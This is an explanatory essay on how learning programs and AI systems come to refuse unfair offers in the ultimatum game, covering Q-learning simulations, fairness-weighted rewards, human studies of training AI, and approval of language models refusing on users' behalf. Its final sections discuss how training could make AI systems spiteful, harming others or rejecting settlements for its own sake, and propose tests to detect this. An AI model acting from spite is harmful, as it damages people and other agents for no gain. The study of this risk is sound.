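A program that learns only from its earnings will learn to accept low offers if it plays one-shot games with strangers. Suppose it is offered 2 euros each time and initially estimates that it will earn 1 euro whether it accepts or refuses. After each try, it moves the estimate for the answer it gave a tenth of the way towards what it earned. Accepting once raises the estimate for accepting to 1.10 euros, and refusing once lowers the estimate for refusing to 0.90. With more tries, the estimates approach 2 and 0. The program's answer doesn't affect the next stranger's offer, so no later gain makes up for a refusal.

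However, if proposers can see the program's threshold and are willing to meet it, the program earns more by setting a higher one, so it learns to demand well over half the money.

Refusing can also pay when the program plays repeatedly with the same partner. Suppose the proposer keeps offering l euros out of 10 as long as the responder accepts, but switches permanently to 5 after n refusals. Let γ (gamma) be the value today of 1 euro received in the next round. Accepting every offer is worth l / (1 − γ) in total, while refusing n times and then collecting 5 each round is worth 5γⁿ / (1 − γ). Refusing is therefore better when

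γⁿ > l / 5

If γ is 0.9 and the low offer is 3 euros, the responder can refuse four times without losing money overall, but not five. If γ is 0.1, even one refusal loses money overall unless the low offer is below 0.50 euros.

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding fairness*, simulated pairs of programs that learned in this way. The programs used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action as its immediate reward plus the discounted value of expected future rewards. The only reward was money. The programs took turns as proposer and responder for 100 million rounds. Each offer or threshold could be low, equal or high, and the programs chose it based on the offer and threshold in the previous round.

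When the programs learned gradually from many past rounds and γ was 0.9, most ended up offering and demanding half. When γ was 0.1, they settled on low offers and low thresholds. The table compares how many times a responder can refuse without ending up worse off overall, according to the inequality above, with the simulation results for γ = 0.9.

| Low offer out of 10 | Refusals the responder can afford | Equal offers and thresholds in the simulations |
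|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | Nearly all |
| 2.5 | 6 | About 80% |
| 4.5 | 1, just breaking even | About half |

The programs found these outcomes by trial and error. When a responder that had been accepting low offers tried rejecting anything below half, the deal failed. If the proposer then raised its offer to half, both programs earned money and kept to the equal split. If it didn't, the responder went back to accepting low offers. Once a pair had settled on one pattern, occasional random choices seldom changed it.

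Zheng and colleagues conclude that a desire for long-term reward is enough to explain fairness, without outside influences such as reputation. But their programs met the same partners again, whereas many people refuse low offers from strangers they will never meet again. The results were similar when 50 programs were arranged in a row, but each program still played repeatedly with its two neighbors and learned about each one separately. Proposers could also make only three different offers, so they couldn't test whether a responder who insisted on 5 would settle for 4.90.

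*A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes a second study, in which players on a grid learned to raise, lower or keep their offers and thresholds. Fairness was again higher when players valued past experience and future rewards. It was also higher than when players copied successful neighbors. According to the review, few experiments with people have directly tested the principles behind these models, and other learning models might produce the same behavior.

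### When fairness is part of the reward

In those simulations, fairness emerged although the programs were learning only to earn money. *Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework* (Zhang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) added a bonus to the reward whenever both players earned the same amount. A weight w between 0 and 1 set how much the bonus counted compared with money. When only money counted, about 85% of offers and acceptance thresholds were half the total. As w increased, proposers came to offer half almost every time, while responders' tendency to insist on half rose, fell, and then rose again.

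This is partly because refusing also earns the fairness bonus, since both players then get nothing. Suppose the pie is 1, the low offer is 0.3 and the bonus is 0.2. In the current round, accepting is worth (1 − w) × 0.3 and refusing is worth w × 0.2.

| Weight on fairness (w) | Value of accepting 0.3 | Value of refusing | Responders' most common threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.04 | Half |
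| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.10 | Low |
| 0.8 | 0.06 | 0.16 | Half |

When w is 0.8, refusing a low offer is immediately worth more than accepting it. When w is 0.2, refusing is immediately worth less, but responders can still gain in later rounds by getting proposers to offer half. When w is 0.5, the bonus already leads proposers to offer half, so responders gain little by insisting on it. When only fairness counts, an equal split and no deal are equally good, and responders chose all three thresholds about equally often, including one too high for an equal split to meet.

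Zhang and colleagues call the responders at moderate pressure "forgiving" because they would accept an occasional low offer. A proposer that had not learned to share could easily exploit these responders. A developer who rewarded fairness in every program could get good offers within the group while removing the refusals that would protect it from outsiders.

### Refusing to teach an AI fairness

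Programs can also learn from people's refusals, and people refuse more often when they know this. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments, each with roughly 200 to 300 participants according to WashU Arts & Sciences. Participants who were told their answers would train an AI to make offers refused more unfair offers than other participants did, even when they would not benefit from the training. The researchers later invited participants back and told them their answers would no longer train an AI. Those who had trained one before still refused more often, which the researchers interpret as a habit.

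An earlier paper, *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023), describes the method. In the first experiment, 213 people answered 24 offers of $1 to $6 out of $10, half supposedly from an AI and half from people. In the training group, a picture of a webcam reminded participants that an AI would learn from their answers, and they expected to meet this AI in a later session. They refused more offers of $1 to $3 than the control group did (p = 0.01), but no more offers of $4 to $6. Whether an offer supposedly came from an AI or a person made no significant difference.

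Participants in the training group might have refused in order to get better offers in the later session. In a second experiment, Treiman and colleagues therefore told some people that only others would meet the AI, and these people also refused more unfair offers. But refusing cost them very little. In the first experiment, the bonus was 5% of the earnings from one of 24 rounds, chosen at random, so refusing 3 dollars cost about 0.6 cents on average.

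These results fit Abbink and colleagues' finding that people refused more often when a refusal could teach proposers to make better offers. An AI proposer that learns from many people's refusals should make better offers, and it could apply that lesson to everyone it deals with. But an AI responder trained to copy the same refusals would refuse more often than people normally do.

### Do people approve of a model refusing for them?

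In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) predicted that people would disapprove when a language model refuses an offer on someone's behalf. In their experiment, 1,505 people in the United States rated how socially appropriate it would be to refuse each possible division, from nothing to the whole sum. In one version a person refused, and in another a language model refused on a person's behalf. Participants could earn a bonus by giving the most common answer, so they had to judge what other people would think.

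Overall, the ratings did not differ significantly between the two versions (p = 0.17). For offers of 0 to 2 out of 10, participants rated the model's refusals about 0.1 points lower on a scale from −1 to 1, but these differences were not significant after the researchers adjusted for testing 11 offers. Participants may have slightly disapproved of the refusals, but the study rules out strong disapproval.

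In a separate experiment with 1,153 people in the United Kingdom, participants considered an equal split the most appropriate choice for both human and AI dictators, but rated low offers as less appropriate when they came from a model. Niszczota and Antoniou conclude that people don't object to machines enforcing fairness. However, the participants rated imaginary refusals and had no money at stake, so people might be less approving if their own model turned down 200 dollars.

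### The case for removing spite

The main argument for training AI systems not to refuse unfair offers is that spite might develop along with refusal. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, by Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, defines a spiteful agent as one that, at least under some conditions, wants to frustrate others' preferences as an end in itself. The definition includes vengefulness, but not punishment used only to deter others. A responder who refuses 2 euros solely to get better offers later would therefore not be spiteful.

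Some researchers worry that spite makes conflict more likely. Suppose two AI systems could fight over a resource, and each would lose 4 units by fighting. If one of them counts each unit the other loses as a gain of half a unit for itself, its net loss is only 2 units. It may then turn down settlements that an agent without spite would accept. It might also harm others even when it gains nothing else.

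Macé and colleagues suggest several ways in which training could produce spite. Spite could act as a commitment device, like the anger in Frank's argument. It could also arise if developers select the program that does best relative to its rivals, since harming a rival then improves a program's ranking. A model could copy spite from people who retaliate even when they gain nothing. Or spite could appear by accident, when a tendency that worked in training carries over to situations where it does harm.

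To prevent this, they suggest judging programs by their earnings instead of their rank, rewarding them for benefiting others, and removing spiteful examples from human data. Developers could also search for situations that provoke conflict and penalize spiteful responses to them. A reader's comment on *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* suggests that spite in AI systems might come with traits that tend to accompany it in people, such as sadism, so developers might be able to reduce them together.

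The main objection to reducing spite is that an agent without it may get worse deals. Macé and colleagues acknowledge this risk for AI systems that share human values, but expect it to be small because other agents may not know how spiteful a system is, or may have committed to their demands before finding out. They also expect their measures to matter most for systems whose developers failed to give them the intended goals, and they worry less about making those systems easier to exploit. Overall, they think reducing spite is moderately more likely to help than to harm.

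Their first reason is weaker for a widely available language model, because proposers can question a copy of it beforehand and would soon notice if training against spite had lowered the smallest offer it would accept.

### Can refusal survive without a taste for harm?

Programs can learn to refuse without being rewarded for harming others. In the Q-learning experiments in *Decoding fairness*, many programs learned to insist on half even though they earned nothing from their partners' losses. A user could also give a bargaining model a minimum to enforce, which would require no desire to punish anyone. Neither method guarantees that a trained model will refuse at the right times, since it could also refuse where that achieves nothing.

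Macé and colleagues point out that a taste for punishment may be easier to learn than a calculation of when punishment is useful. A program with this taste could behave well throughout training if its partners made only fair offers, but training would then never correct an excessively harsh response to unfair ones. The "forgiving" responders have the opposite problem. They never learn to refuse low offers because proposers always offer them half. To preserve refusal without making it too harsh, developers would probably need to keep including unfair offers in training and check how the program responds.

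A test for spite could give a responder two ways to refuse an offer of 2 out of 10. Both would leave the responder with nothing, but one would leave the proposer with nothing and the other with 4. Either refusal would make the low offer worse for the proposer than a fair offer that would have earned it 5. A responder that wants only to discourage low offers therefore has no reason to choose the harsher refusal, while one that wants the proposer to lose does. A second test could let the agent secretly pay to reduce someone's earnings after a random draw, when doing so could not affect later offers. An agent that paid anyway would either have a taste for harm or be applying a rule too broadly.
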